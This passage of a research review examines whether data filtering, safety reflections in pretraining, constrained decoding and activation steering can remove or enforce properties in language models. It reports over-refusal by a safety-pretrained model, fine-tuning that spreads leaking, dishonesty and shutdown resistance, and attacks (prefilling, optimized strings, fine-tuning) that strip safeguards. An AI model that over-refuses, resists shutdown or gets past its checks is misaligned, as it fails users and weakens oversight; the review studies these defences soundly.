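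If this explanation is right, leaked documents matter most on topics where the model has little else to learn from. A few bad documents about household chemicals will probably have little influence among thousands of good ones. But if a filter removes nearly everything about a topic, the documents it missed make up almost all of the model's training data on it.

Leakage explains only a small part of the unsafe outputs in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment. They built a stricter training set from images that all four classifiers considered safe, discarding another 14.7% of the pictures. The overall rate of unsafe outputs fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. In the original filtered set, at least two of the other three classifiers had judged 1.0% of the images unsafe. Raising the unsafe share from zero to 1.2% had added about four percentage points to the rate, so leakage of about 1% could account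 for the three-point drop, but not for the 13.6% that remained.

All these training pictures came from other image generators, so the model might have inherited some quirk from them. Friedrich and colleagues checked this by training on filtered images from the web instead, and the rate rose to 23.1%. They conclude that the model can probably combine elements that are safe on their own into unsafe pictures. The image generators in Zhao and colleagues' experiments showed a harmless version of the same ability when they produced new combinations of color and shape.

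### Harmful answers from harmless facts

Researchers can use MedSafetyWorld, the invented world of drugs and outcomes, to test composition without leakage. In its simpler version, 10,000 made-up drugs lead to 1,500 made-up outcomes, some safe and some unsafe. A program writes every sentence from a list of causes and effects, so it can also identify the harmful ones.

Sentences that go from a drug to an unsafe outcome serve as warnings, and only those that go from the outcome to the drug are harmful. For safe outcomes, the corpus can include both directions, such as "Drug A lowers blood pressure" and "One can lower blood pressure with drug A."

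Li and colleagues compared four ways to prepare the data, apart from their own method of adding safety reflections.

| Data setting | "Drug B causes heart failure" | "To cause heart failure, use drug B" |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Kept | Kept |
| Filtering | Kept | Removed |
| Stricter filtering | Removed | Removed |
| Rewriting | Kept | Rewritten to describe the outcome as dangerous |

For each setting, they trained a small model with 135 million weights on about 2.5 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it to answer ordinary questions and refuse harmful ones. One attack prefilled the model's response with either the word "the" or a label that marked the answer as safe. The other, benign fine-tuning, trained the model further on harmless questions from the same world. An attack succeeded only if the model named a drug that actually caused the unsafe outcome.

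After filtering, prefilling succeeded 30.6% of the time and benign fine-tuning 43.2%. Guessing can't explain these rates, because only a handful of the 10,000 drugs would have been correct for a typical outcome. The training data contained no sentence that went from an unsafe outcome to its cause. But it did include the fact that drug B causes heart failure, and the model had learned from the safe examples how to go from an outcome back to a drug. Together these were enough to produce the harmful answer. Refusal training did little to prevent this once the attacker had written the first word.

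Stricter filtering removed one of the two ingredients. With no sentence linking drug B to heart failure, the model had nothing to reverse, and both attacks almost never succeeded. However, accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. These questions were of three kinds: what a drug does when the outcome is safe, what it does when the outcome is unsafe, and which drug produces a safe outcome. If a model had answered all three kinds equally well and then started getting every question of the second kind wrong, its accuracy would have fallen from 73.5% to 49%. The actual drop is close to that, so most of it probably came from losing the warnings themselves. A patient who asked this model whether drug B was safe would no longer get a useful answer.

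A curator could instead remove the other ingredient by deleting every sentence that starts with an outcome and then names a drug, but the model would then presumably struggle to tell a doctor which drug lowers blood pressure. Ordinary users need both ingredients of the harmful ability.

Li and colleagues report that neither filtering nor rewriting alone prevented models from acting on harmful behavior that they had generalized from safe data. Among the settings they compared, filtered data with added safety reflections gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering ordinary questions.

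MedSafetyWorld probably makes this kind of composition easier than in real text. Programs wrote each fact in hundreds of sentences, and a single step leads from the allowed fact to the harmful answer. A recipe for something dangerous might need dozens of steps and details that no harmless document contains. But larger models can carry out longer chains of reasoning than a model with 135 million weights. The experiment shows that removing every harmful sentence isn't sufficient, but it doesn't measure how often this matters for a particular danger.

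### Not knowing what to refuse

A model that has read only safe text may continue a harmful conversation as readily as a harmless one, just as a person who has never heard of phishing is more likely to answer a phishing email. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using models with 1.7 billion weights and a budget of 600 billion training tokens.

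One model was trained only on safe text. Others switched from safe text to a broader mixture after 20% or 60% of training, or used the mixture from the start. The mixture included example requests and refusals, as well as harmful web pages that another model had rewritten to explain why the content was dangerous. One version also included harmful passages marked with a special warning tag.

The researchers then gave each base model the beginning of a harmful text and checked whether it would continue. They used ordinary top-k sampling with k = 10. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe, and the safest were those that switched to the mixture after 20% or 60% of training.

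One possible explanation is that the safe-only model had never learned to tell safe text from harmful text. Sam and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to distinguish the two using only a model's activations. These classifiers did better when the model had started training on the mixture earlier, especially if the mixture included warning tags. So the added material gave models a clearer internal distinction between safe and harmful text.

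The safe-only model's training data, however, lacked both descriptions of harmful content and examples of refusal, and the experiment can't determine how much each mattered. Training on refusals might make a model safer without teaching it much about the harm. The models that switched earlier were also trained on more of the added material, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of timing. Sam and colleagues point out that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of this material, so quantity alone doesn't explain the results.

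The best time to switch also depended on how the model generated its answers. The researchers tried both top-k sampling and SafeBeam, which generates several candidate continuations at once and repeatedly drops the half most likely to be followed by the warning tag.

| Model and test | Safest start with top-k sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | After 20% or 60% of pretraining | From the start |
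| After instruction tuning | After 20% or 60% | From the start |
| After further fine-tuning on math | After about 20% | From the start |
| Against automatically optimized attack strings | No clear difference | After 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam works only if the model has learned to associate the tag with harmful text, which probably explains why it usually benefited from the longest exposure. For top-k sampling, Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may learn safety more thoroughly once it has a good grasp of language and the world. Either way, a ranking of training sets by safety is valid only for a particular way of running the model.

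Adding the extra material didn't noticeably reduce the models' other abilities. Average scores on seven standard benchmarks ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model trained on the mixture from the start scored highest. Earlier exposure also made models slightly more likely to answer harmless requests under top-k sampling.

The mixture came from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by many of the same researchers. That paper combined filtering with rewritten text, refusals and warning tags, and reduced the success rate of attacks on standard safety benchmarks from 38.8% to 8.4%. This is a large improvement, but it is evidence for the combination rather than for filtering alone. The safe-only model did so badly in the later study that the added material probably accounts for much of the improvement.

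A model can also refuse harmless requests. When Li and colleagues tested Maini and colleagues' model, it refused to write an itinerary for a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare, saying, among other reasons, that the style wasn't culturally appropriate. It also refused to help advertise diapers. It gave helpful answers to 88.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 93.7% for a model with conventional pretraining. A model can therefore learn to refuse from examples without learning exactly when it should.

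### Harmless-looking data that changes behavior

A filter checks documents one by one against a definition of harm, so it can miss an effect that comes from patterns spread across many documents. The green-list watermark is a mild example, since models can learn it even though readers don't notice it.

Similarly, a model trained on another model's outputs can acquire a trait that the outputs never mention, which is called subliminal learning. *A balloon effect* (Kim and Choi, 2026) summarizes earlier work in which lists of numbers passed on a preference for a particular animal. A filter for animal names would find nothing to remove from such lists.

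Kim and Choi tested whether forbidding the surface patterns that reveal a trait removes the trait itself. They studied 16 traits: eight preferences for rare animals and eight emotions. Blocking one pattern often caused another to appear. When they applied the same restrictions to all the rare-animal models, the trait could still be identified correctly from the outputs in 45 of 48 cases, compared with six expected by chance. However, a student model doesn't necessarily learn everything that remains. In one comparison, the broadest restriction reduced the measured transfer to a quarter of its original level. Intervening inside the model that produced the data, instead of on its outputs, cut the transfer by half.

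Dispositions more serious than a fondness for ravens can also spread. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic records of AI agents at work, including some hostile actions toward other agents. In separate tests, the model's rate of leaking confidential information rose from 4.6% to 24.9%. Dixit concludes that removing harmful actions from such records isn't enough, because the records can still pass on dispositions of the model that wrote them, even after their content is checked. Broad safety benchmarks didn't reveal the increase in leaks, because results worsened by similar amounts for all the fine-tuned models.

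Side effects can also arise by accident. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a business-skills dataset and later found that the dataset had made the model more dishonest, according to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026). To study such effects, the researchers assembled 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary post-training data but change a model's behavior in ways a reader of the data wouldn't expect. The datasets cover eight behaviors, including resistance to being shut down, and many affect models of different sizes and from different families.

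Ye and colleagues then asked machine learning researchers to predict which behavior a dataset would cause. On a sample of 64 datasets, the researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A leading AI model was right 86% of the time, so automated review may catch some effects that human reviewers miss. Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets with these side effects, so their collection doesn't show how common the effects are in ordinary data.

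All of these experiments used fine-tuning. In pretraining, the same data would be part of a much larger and more varied mixture, which might weaken its influence. But the results show that training data can make a model misbehave even when every document has passed an accurate inspection.

### What filtering does limit

Filtering works better when the harm depends on specific knowledge that the model can't infer from the rest of its data. The stricter setting in MedSafetyWorld is the clearest case, because a model whose training data never describes what a drug does can't recommend it as a poison. The vintage language models are a less artificial example. Their filters were imperfect, but the models still showed very little knowledge of events after their cutoff dates.

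Image generators show the same difference between kinds of content. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, the amount of nudity and sexual content in the outputs closely followed the share of unsafe images in the training set, but hate and self-harm content showed no significant relationship with that share. A model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, whereas a humiliating scene may consist of ordinary people and objects arranged in an unkind way. Curators therefore can't decide what to filter by volume alone. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original set but added only 0.8 percentage points to unsafe outputs, while nudity made up 27.9% and added 1.8 points.

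A comparison of 17 publicly available image models, released between October 2022 and early 2026, fits this pattern. The overall share of unsafe outputs rose by about six percentage points a year. Depictions of nudity stayed flat while depictions of self-harm increased, as one would expect if developers filtered explicit images but left most other categories unfiltered. Newer models also draw more realistically and follow prompts more closely, so the overall rise may not be due to less careful filtering.

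In these experiments, removing the unsafe images also had no measurable effect on picture quality or on how well the pictures matched their prompts, and it worked about equally well on sets of 1 million and 8 million images. Filtering reduced performance much more in MedSafetyWorld because the stricter filter there removed facts that the accuracy test covered. Filtering out detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens would similarly make a model much less useful if many of its users were doctors or biologists, but not if users rarely needed that knowledge.

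A model can still learn later what it did not learn in pretraining. In *DETER*, a model pretrained on text without medical documents caught up with one pretrained on unfiltered text, as measured by loss on medical papers, after training on only about 100,000 tokens of such papers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also reports that relatively little further training can reverse the effect of filtering.

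## What happened when a safety check was written into every passage?

Safety Reflection Pretraining, which Li and colleagues propose, adds a safety verdict to every passage in the training text, harmless or not, instead of removing text. This makes it an unusually direct test of how a property present in all training data affects the finished model.

### How the checks enter the text

The software joins neighboring sentences into passages of at most 100 words, and a 600-million-parameter classifier labels each passage safe or unsafe. Each label appears between two markers that open and close the reflection, and an end token follows each unsafe label.

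In this invented example, the passages are much shorter than real ones and the insertions are in bold.

> A garden shed needs a dry floor and a lock that closes properly. Check both before winter. **Safe.** Few people count their tools, so a thief who takes one at a time may go unnoticed for months. Start with your neighbor's drill. **Unsafe: nonviolent illegal acts. End of text.** Paint the door every third spring. **Safe.**

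The harmful passage and the text after it stay in the corpus, so the model still learns to write such passages, but it also learns that a warning and a stop come next.

The position of the label matters. Maini and colleagues had put warning tags only into harmful documents, at random places, so a tag could come before the sentence that made the document harmful. Such a tag doesn't show whether what the model has just written is harmful. To use these tags, Sam and colleagues paired them with SafeBeam, a decoding method that drops continuations likely to lead to a tag. A model trained on regular reflections needs no special decoding, because it produces the check as part of its ordinary output.

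The main model has 1.7 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that its makers had already filtered for quality and safety. If 100 words are about 130 tokens, its training included at least 700 million checks. Li and colleagues also trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 4 billion weights.

They then fine-tuned each model on example conversations in the same format, with one check on the user's request at the start of the answer and another after each passage of the answer. When the reflections were in every passage of the 100 billion tokens of pretraining text but not in the post-training data, they gave no protection. The odds argument may explain this. Without the reflections, the example conversations show an assistant that never checks its answers. These conversations are a small part of the training data,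 but they most resemble actual use, since hardly any other training text looks like a conversation with an assistant.

### Attacks on the finished model

Li and colleagues compared their model with two others of the same size and architecture. One was a conventional model whose pretraining and post-training data came from the same sources but had no reflections. The other was SafeLM, which Maini and colleagues had trained on filtered and rewritten text. All three refused nearly every plain harmful request, so only the attacks revealed differences between them.

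The reflection model had the lowest attack success rate of the three in every test with fixed weights. The gap was clearest for a variant whose reflections also contained a hint of about 15 words on what the next passage would cover. When an attacker had written the opening words of the answer, the conventional model complied with 64.2% of harmful requests, SafeLM with 60.9% and this variant with 0.3%. When the prompt contained automatically optimized strings, the conventional model complied with 21% to 36% of requests, depending on the test set, SafeLM with 24% to 25% and the variant with at most 1.1%.

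When an attacker prefills the start of an answer, the model skips its check on the user's request but still checks the answer. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an attacker started an answer about breaking into a car. The model added one short, garbled sentence, labeled the passage as a nonviolent crime and stopped. Since the check comes after the passage, a model could in principle write up to 100 harmful words first. A provider could address this by holding back each passage until the model has checked it.

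Every "Unsafe" verdict ends the answer, so a false alarm can cut off a harmless one. If a model wrongly flagged 3.6% of safe passages, the labeling classifier's error rate on safe benchmark answers, it would cut off about 31% of harmless ten-passage answers (1 − 0.964^10). But the benchmarks contain many borderline cases, and the rate on everyday requests seems to be much lower. The variant with hints gave helpful answers to 92.7% of ordinary requests, one percentage point less than the conventional model, and scored slightly higher on six tests of knowledge and common sense (48.8% against 47.6%). Most of those requests probably led to short answers, so the figures are weaker evidence about long ones.

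### A missing check and a wrong verdict

A harmful passage can get through in two ways. The model may omit the check, or it may make the check and output "Safe". If *o* is the probability of an omission and *m* is the probability that a check misses unsafe text, then

$$P(\text{harmful passage gets through}) = o+(1-o)\,m$$

If the check misses 9% of harmful passages (*m* = 9%), a model that always includes it still lets through 9% of them, and one that omits it a fifth of the time lets through 27%. Training the model to include the check every time reduces the omission rate, *o*, to zero but doesn't change *m*.

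Li and colleagues sorted the failures under prefilling and optimized strings into these two kinds. At every model size, the reflection model seldom omitted the check. They suggest this is because prefilled harmful words don't stop the model from judging what it writes next, and because the automated search has trouble finding a string that suppresses the reflection. The model therefore wrote the check very reliably, but some of its verdicts were still wrong.

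To find out what pretraining contributed, the researchers trained another model that had reflections only in post-training. This is the fairest comparison in the work because the two models differ only in whether the pretraining text also contained reflections. Each model classified answers from several safety benchmarks.

| Measure | Reflections in post-training only | Reflections in both stages |
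|---|---|---|
| Share of unsafe answers recognized (recall) | 80.4% | 91.2% |
| Share of "unsafe" verdicts that were right (precision) | 97.8% | 94.9% |

With reflections in both stages, the share of unsafe answers that the model missed fell from 19.6% to 8.8%, but false alarms rose somewhat. Under attack, the model with post-training reflections alone also omitted the check more often, but its more common failure was labeling harmful text as safe. The likely reason for the difference is that post-training data contains a limited range of harmful text, while web pages deal with harm in many more settings and styles.

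The classifier that wrote the labels caught 91.3% of unsafe answers on the same benchmarks, almost exactly the model's recall of 91.2%. So training on more text labeled by that classifier probably wouldn't have improved the model's judgments much.

The model misses 9% of unsafe answers but complied with only about 1% of requests under attack. One reason is that a long answer gets several checks. If each check missed 8.8% of unsafe passages independently, a harmful answer of three passages would escape all three only 0.07% of the time. Real errors are probably correlated, though, because a model that misjudges the first passage on a topic is likely to misjudge the next one too. Another reason is that many test requests are blatant, so the model can refuse before it writes anything harmful.

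The earlier experiments with rules in training data point to the same division between format and verdict. A model needs only to detect that a passage of a certain length has ended to produce the format, but the right verdict requires working out what the passage means and what someone could do with it, which may depend on all the text before it.

Models that saw reflections only in post-training got rapidly better at the verdict as size increased, though at 4 billion weights they still trailed models that had also seen reflections in pretraining. Li and colleagues suggest that developers of larger models might annotate only a later part of the corpus and keep much of the benefit. This would save money, since their annotation system takes about 3,200 GPU-hours to process 100 billion tokens.

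### Reflections in the invented medical world

Li and colleagues used MedSafetyWorld to test whether reflections help prevent harmful answers that a model pieces together from safe facts. They trained the model on the filtered corpus and also taught it to reflect.

| Treatment of harmful sentences | Success of prefilling | Success after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten to stress the danger | 43.0% | 62.0% |
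| Removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Removed, with reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Rewriting did worse than deletion, perhaps because a sentence that calls an outcome dangerous can still link that outcome to the drug that causes it. Compared with filtering alone, adding reflections cut the success of prefilling to a quarter and the success of benign fine-tuning to about a twentieth. The model also kept the facts that ordinary users need, answering 75.0% of harmless questions correctly, compared with 53.9% after the stricter filtering.

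The reflections changed whether the model acted on what it could infer. They can't have worked by hiding information, because the model with reflections had the same facts as the model without them. This change is closer to a disposition than anything filtering produced, but prefilling still succeeded about one time in 13.

### When the provider no longer controls the training

In their main fine-tuning tests, Li and colleagues assume that a company keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers submit training data. The company can then protect the model by mixing a few of its own examples into the customer's data (the researchers used about 30) and by setting the template that wraps every conversation. For the reflection model, the researchers changed this template so that each answer started with the marker that opens a reflection, and the model only had to supply the verdict.

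The researchers fine-tuned the model on either school math problems or harmful requests with compliant answers, then asked it plain harmful questions. In a second set of tests, they removed both protections, which anyone who downloads the weights could do.

| Fine-tuning data | Attack success with both protections | Attack success with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 0% | 20.75% |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 7% | 79.5% |

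After the same harmful training, the conventional model and SafeLM complied with more than 75% of requests, even though the researchers had mixed in examples from each model's own post-training data. With SafeBeam, SafeLM's rate was still above 60%. The comparison with the reflection model isn't quite even, since only that model had a template that started the check for it. Still, pretraining on the checks did make them more durable. As harmful training continued, the model with reflections only in post-training quickly stopped producing the checks, while the one with reflections in both stages kept producing them for longer.

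Without the two protections, the model's safety was no longer durable. The model had been trained on the check hundreds of millions of times, but after training on math problems that contained no checks, it complied with a fifth of harmful requests. After harmful training, it complied with 79.5%, in the same range as the models that had never learned to reflect.

This failure differed from those under prompt attacks. In Li and colleagues' example, a model that had gone through harmful training without protection wrote a harmful answer with no reflections. It had stopped judging its text, rather than judging it to be safe. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to fine-tuning data without reflections, which makes the model forget to monitor itself.

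A model can thus keep the format of the safety check without judging correctly, and it may also keep the ability to judge without the format. Under prompt attacks, the format persisted but some of the verdicts were wrong. After math training, the protected model lost the format but complied with no harmful requests, so it seems to have kept the ability to judge. Li and colleagues comment that the model can refuse such requests as long as it remembers to reflect. However, they removed the mixed-in examples and the template together, so the figures don't show how much of the protection came from each.

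A missing check is easier to find than a wrong verdict, because a text search can spot an answer without a reflection. A wrong verdict looks like a right one, so finding it takes a second, better judge. A model that labeled everything "Safe" would get a nearly perfect score on a test that counted only how often it reflects.

More elaborate reflections didn't solve the problem. The variant with hints, which had resisted prompt attacks well, went from complying with none of the harmful requests to 33.5% of them after fine-tuning on math problems without reflections. There is no sign that the longer reflections lasted longer, as they would be expected to if they had tied the check more closely to the model's way of writing.

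*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) found a similar dependence on later data after a different kind of text, first-person reflections on values, was inserted into about 10% of pretraining documents. Further training on chemistry material raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, in models with or without these reflections. Adding 3,000 safety examples to the 60,000 chemistry examples brought the rate back to about 2%. A company that fine-tunes the model itself can easily add such examples, but a developer who publishes the weights can't make anyone else do so.

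## Can a universal property be removed, or enforced, while the model is running?

Whoever runs a model can change its outputs without further training by changing either the activations that produce its token probabilities or the decoding step that picks tokens from those probabilities. Changes to decoding can remove or enforce a property with certainty if a program can check for it. The effects of changing activations are much harder to predict, because the model may end up in states that no training text produced.

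### Forbidding a mark and enforcing a rule

Suppose every sentence in a corpus ends with a special token, ¶. At the end of a sentence, a model trained on this corpus might give ¶ a probability of 99.9%, "The" 0.06% and "A" 0.04%. Setting the probability of ¶ to zero and rescaling the rest raises "The" to 60% and "A" to 40%. The model will then never output the mark, however many marked sentences it was trained on, as long as any other tokens that can spell it out are blocked too. A green-list watermark has no token of its own, but someone with the key could largely cancel it by lowering the scores of the green tokens.

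Constrained decoding uses the same operation to enforce a rule, by blocking every token that could no longer lead to an output that obeys it. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the new probability of a token $s_t$ as

$$P_C(s_t\mid s_{<t})=\frac{P(s_t\mid s_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[s_t\in V_C(s_{<t})]}{\sum_{s'\in V_C(s_{<t})}P(s'\mid s_{<t})}$$

Here $s_{<t}$ is the text so far, $V_C(s_{<t})$ is the set of allowed tokens, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. Softmax can't produce these zeros, so they have to come from outside the model.

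*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. An output is five binary digits, and it is valid if it is 00000 or starts with 1, so 17 of the 32 possible strings are valid. The model picks each digit with even odds, so without a constraint it breaks the rule 47% of the time. The constraint allows only zeros after a first digit of 0 and any digits after a first digit of 1, which makes every output valid.

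This guarantees the property for every prompt, even after steering or further training, because the program blocks invalid tokens whatever scores the model gives them. The guarantee requires that the program correctly identify which partial outputs can still be completed, that at least one allowed token have a positive probability, and that the output have room to finish. For example, a length limit can cut off a computer-readable record before its closing bracket.

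None of this depends on the training data. A developer could force a model trained entirely on capitals to write in lower case, as long as its vocabulary contains lower-case letters. The guarantee comes from running the model with the decoding program, so it is lost if someone copies the weights and runs them without the program.

### Drawing again until an output passes

Rejection sampling is simpler. The system generates a complete output, checks it, and starts again if it breaks the rule. If a share *v* of outputs break the rule, the average number of tries is

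$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}k\,v^{k-1}(1-v)=\frac{1}{1-v}$$

| Violation rate | Average number of tries | Chance that ten tries all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 50% | 2 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 90% | 10 | 35% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 99% |

Resampling takes few tries when training has already made violations rare. Long outputs need more, because each step is another chance of a violation. At its measured error rate, the Othello model trained on championship games would need about 24 tries to produce one fully legal 60-move game, while a program that blocked illegal moves would need only one. An attacker can also increase the number of tries needed by choosing a prompt for which *v* is close to 1.

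*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that nothing limits how many samples the system may have to reject. A real system therefore needs a fallback, such as returning an error message after ten failures. It then never returns an invalid output, but it sometimes returns no answer.

Unlike constrained decoding, rejection sampling preserves the model's relative probabilities among valid outputs. In the five-digit example, it needs 1.9 tries on average and returns each of the 17 valid strings equally often. Constrained decoding returns 00000 half the time, because the model picks 0 as the first digit with probability one half and the constraint then forces the remaining digits to be 0. This gives 00000 the probability of all 15 invalid strings, which also start with 0, while each of the other 16 valid strings keeps its original probability of 1/32.

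To correct this, the decoder would multiply the probability of each allowed token by the chance that the model would then produce a valid output without the constraint. That chance is 1/16 after a first digit of 0 and 1 after a first digit of 1. The adjusted weights are 1/32 and 16/32, which rescale to the correct probabilities of 1/17 and 16/17. In general, nobody can calculate this chance exactly, because it depends on all possible continuations.

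Özgü and colleagues train a small program to estimate it from 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar. On grammars for logical expressions and database queries, the best versions reduced the KL divergence from the correct distribution by 75–80% compared with plain constrained decoding. They took at most 1.25 times as long, while a method based on repeated sampling took up to 20 times as long. The correction only reweights tokens that the constraint already allows, so the outputs are still guaranteed to satisfy the constraint.

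### Whether constraints make answers worse

A constraint could enforce its rule and still make the answer worse. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) is about models with under 3 billion weights, which may need to write out intermediate steps that a rigid format has no room for. The worst case is a wrong answer in a valid format, because the software that receives it won't detect a problem.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Across six open-weight models, asking for a format such as JSON or LaTeX lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three newer closed models lost little or nothing from the request, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost an average of 15.9 points when the format was enforced, mostly in formats other than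 JSON. Letting a model reason freely first and format the answer afterward recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion. They hold the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed and constrain only the final answer. If the correct answer $Y^*$ itself obeys the constraint, then

$$P_C(Y^*)=\frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t}\ \ge\ P(Y^*)$$

where $Z_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step *t*, which can't exceed 1. The constraint therefore can't make the correct answer less likely. In one test, models had to join the last letters of four names, and the constraint required exactly four letters. A model with 1.7 billion weights improved from 60.7% to 66.1%.

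The two results conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues often had models reason inside the required format, so the constraint also affected the reasoning, an effect the inequality doesn't cover. They also tried to recover answers from badly formatted outputs, while Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if software couldn't extract it. A constraint that repairs the format will look better under Nguyen and colleagues' scoring.

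A universal property such as lower case or valid JSON can be enforced exactly, usually with little loss in the quality of the model's answers. The loss is greatest when the rule excludes something the model needs to work out the answer.

### Why this can't guarantee honesty or harmlessness

Constrained decoding and rejection sampling enforce whatever the checking program tests. If the program only approximates the property, so will the outputs. Suppose a share *v* of a model's answers are harmful, a classifier misses a share *m* of these, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the safe ones. After rejection sampling, the harmful share of the answers that pass is

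$$\frac{vm}{vm+(1-v)(1-f)}$$

With the error rates of the classifier behind the safety reflections (*m* = 8.7% and *f* = 3.6%), rejection sampling would reduce the share of harmful answers from 10% to 1%. But if an attack had made 90% of the answers harmful, 45% of those that passed would still be harmful. An attacker who searched for answers that this classifier misses could raise that share further.

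A more accurate classifier would help, but some kinds of output have no perfect check. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves this for computer programs, which language models often write. The proof adapts Rice's theorem, a classic result about what computers can determine about programs. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever perform a harmful action, such as deleting a hospital's records. For any computation, we could write a program that runs it and deletes the records if it finishes. This program is harmful exactly when the computation finishes, so the checker could determine whether any computation will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this.

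A checker can still block every harmful program if it also rejects some safe ones. For example, it could allow only programs written in a small language with no delete command, and constrained decoding could enforce that language exactly. This guarantee comes from limiting what the model can express, but ordinary English has no comparable subset that is both safe and useful for answering most questions.

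*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that for every language model, there is another model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are puzzles that take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve, however many computers work on them at once. The theorem rules out an efficient filter that works for every possible model. It doesn't imply that ordinary harmful answers are this hard to detect, because both the second model and the standard of harm are built for the proof.

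Honesty is difficult to enforce for another reason, which is that it depends on what the speaker believes. "The safe is empty" is honest from a guard who believes it and a lie from one who has just seen the money inside, and a program that reads only the output can't tell the two apart. A decoder can force a model to state its confidence after every answer, but it can't make that statement match the model's actual confidence.

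### Steering the activations

Steering a model means adding a vector *v*, scaled by a strength α, to its activations. The vector usually comes from contrasting examples. To make a model more formal, a researcher could run it on formal and casual letters, average the activations for each group, and subtract the casual average from the formal one. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the formal letters average (3, 1) and the casual ones (1, 1), then *v* is (2, 0). With α = 0.5, steering moves an activation of (1.2, 0.8) to (2.2, 0.8). The rest of the network then runs as usual on the altered activations.

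Pretraining adjusts the later layers only for activations that the training text produces. A universal property describes the model's outputs from those activations, but steering can produce different activations. This is like giving the French prompt to a model trained on English, except that the steered activations may not correspond to any text.

A simplified calculation shows how steering can produce a capital letter in a model trained only on lower-case text. Suppose the model computes the score of "The" as $w_1h_1+w_2h_2$, and $h_2$ is zero for every training text. The gradient for $w_2$ is the prediction error multiplied by $h_2$, so it is always zero, and $w_2$ keeps its random starting value. If that value is 1.3, steering $h_2$ to 5 adds 6.5 to the score of "The". In the earlier example, where "the" had a score of 5 and "The" a score of 0, this would make "The" the most likely word.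 If $w_2$ had started at −1.3, the same steering would have made "The" even less likely.

Training on more lower-case text wouldn't change $w_2$. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, might bring an unused weight like $w_2$ close to zero. Steering along $h_2$ would then barely affect the score. So whether steering removes the property depends on the starting weights and the training procedure, not on how consistently the corpus had the property.

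### Whether a prompt can produce a steered state

If some prompt could produce each steered state, testing a model with enough prompts might reveal how it would behave under steering. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a prompt can almost never reproduce a steered state exactly. A model accepts prompts up to some maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though enormous. Each prompt produces particular points in a continuous space of activations, so adding a vector to one of these points will, with probability 1, give a point that no prompt produces.

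The proof covers random vectors and vectors calculated from contrasting examples. Someone could deliberately pick a vector that moves one prompt's activation exactly onto another's, but the two activations would then almost surely diverge at the next token.

The researchers also tested three small models, with 0.5 to 1 billion weights. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they took the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to it as it would without steering.

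Another test used prompts with up to 64 examples of the steered behavior. With 32 or more examples, the model often began to behave similarly to the steered model. But its activations moved farther from the steered ones as the number of examples grew, so a prompt and a steering vector can produce similar behavior through different internal states.

However, an exact match is a strict standard. By the same mathematics, two different prompts almost never produce the same activation, so even an ordinary new question puts the model in a state that no training text produced exactly. For a universal property, the state's distance from familiar ones is what matters. The theorem doesn't address this distance, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Their measurements suggest that the distance is large, but they cover only three small models and a limited search. The theorem also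 assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, but the experimental result held in a test with heavily rounded weights.

A developer's claims about prompting and about steering therefore need separate evidence. A model that keeps a property under every known prompt may still lose it under steering. If steering does break the property, a user who can only type text may still be unable to.

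### Does a constant property leave anything to steer?

One could argue that a universal property should be unusually hard to steer away from. A steering vector comes from a contrast, such as the one between polite and rude text. A corpus of only polite text lacks that contrast, so the model may never have developed a direction that separates the two.

Rajendran (2026), in *The Steering Budget*, provides a mathematical version of this idea, although the paper is about steering in general and not about universal properties. Let *L* be a property measured as a number, such as the brightness of an image. Steering that only changes how often the model produces each kind of output in its training data can shift the average of *L* by at most

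$$|\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[L]|\ \le\ \sqrt{\chi^2\cdot\mathrm{Var}(L)}$$

where Var(*L*) is the variance of the property in the training data, and χ² measures how far steering changes the original mix (zero means no change). If the property never varies, its variance is zero, and so is the largest possible shift.

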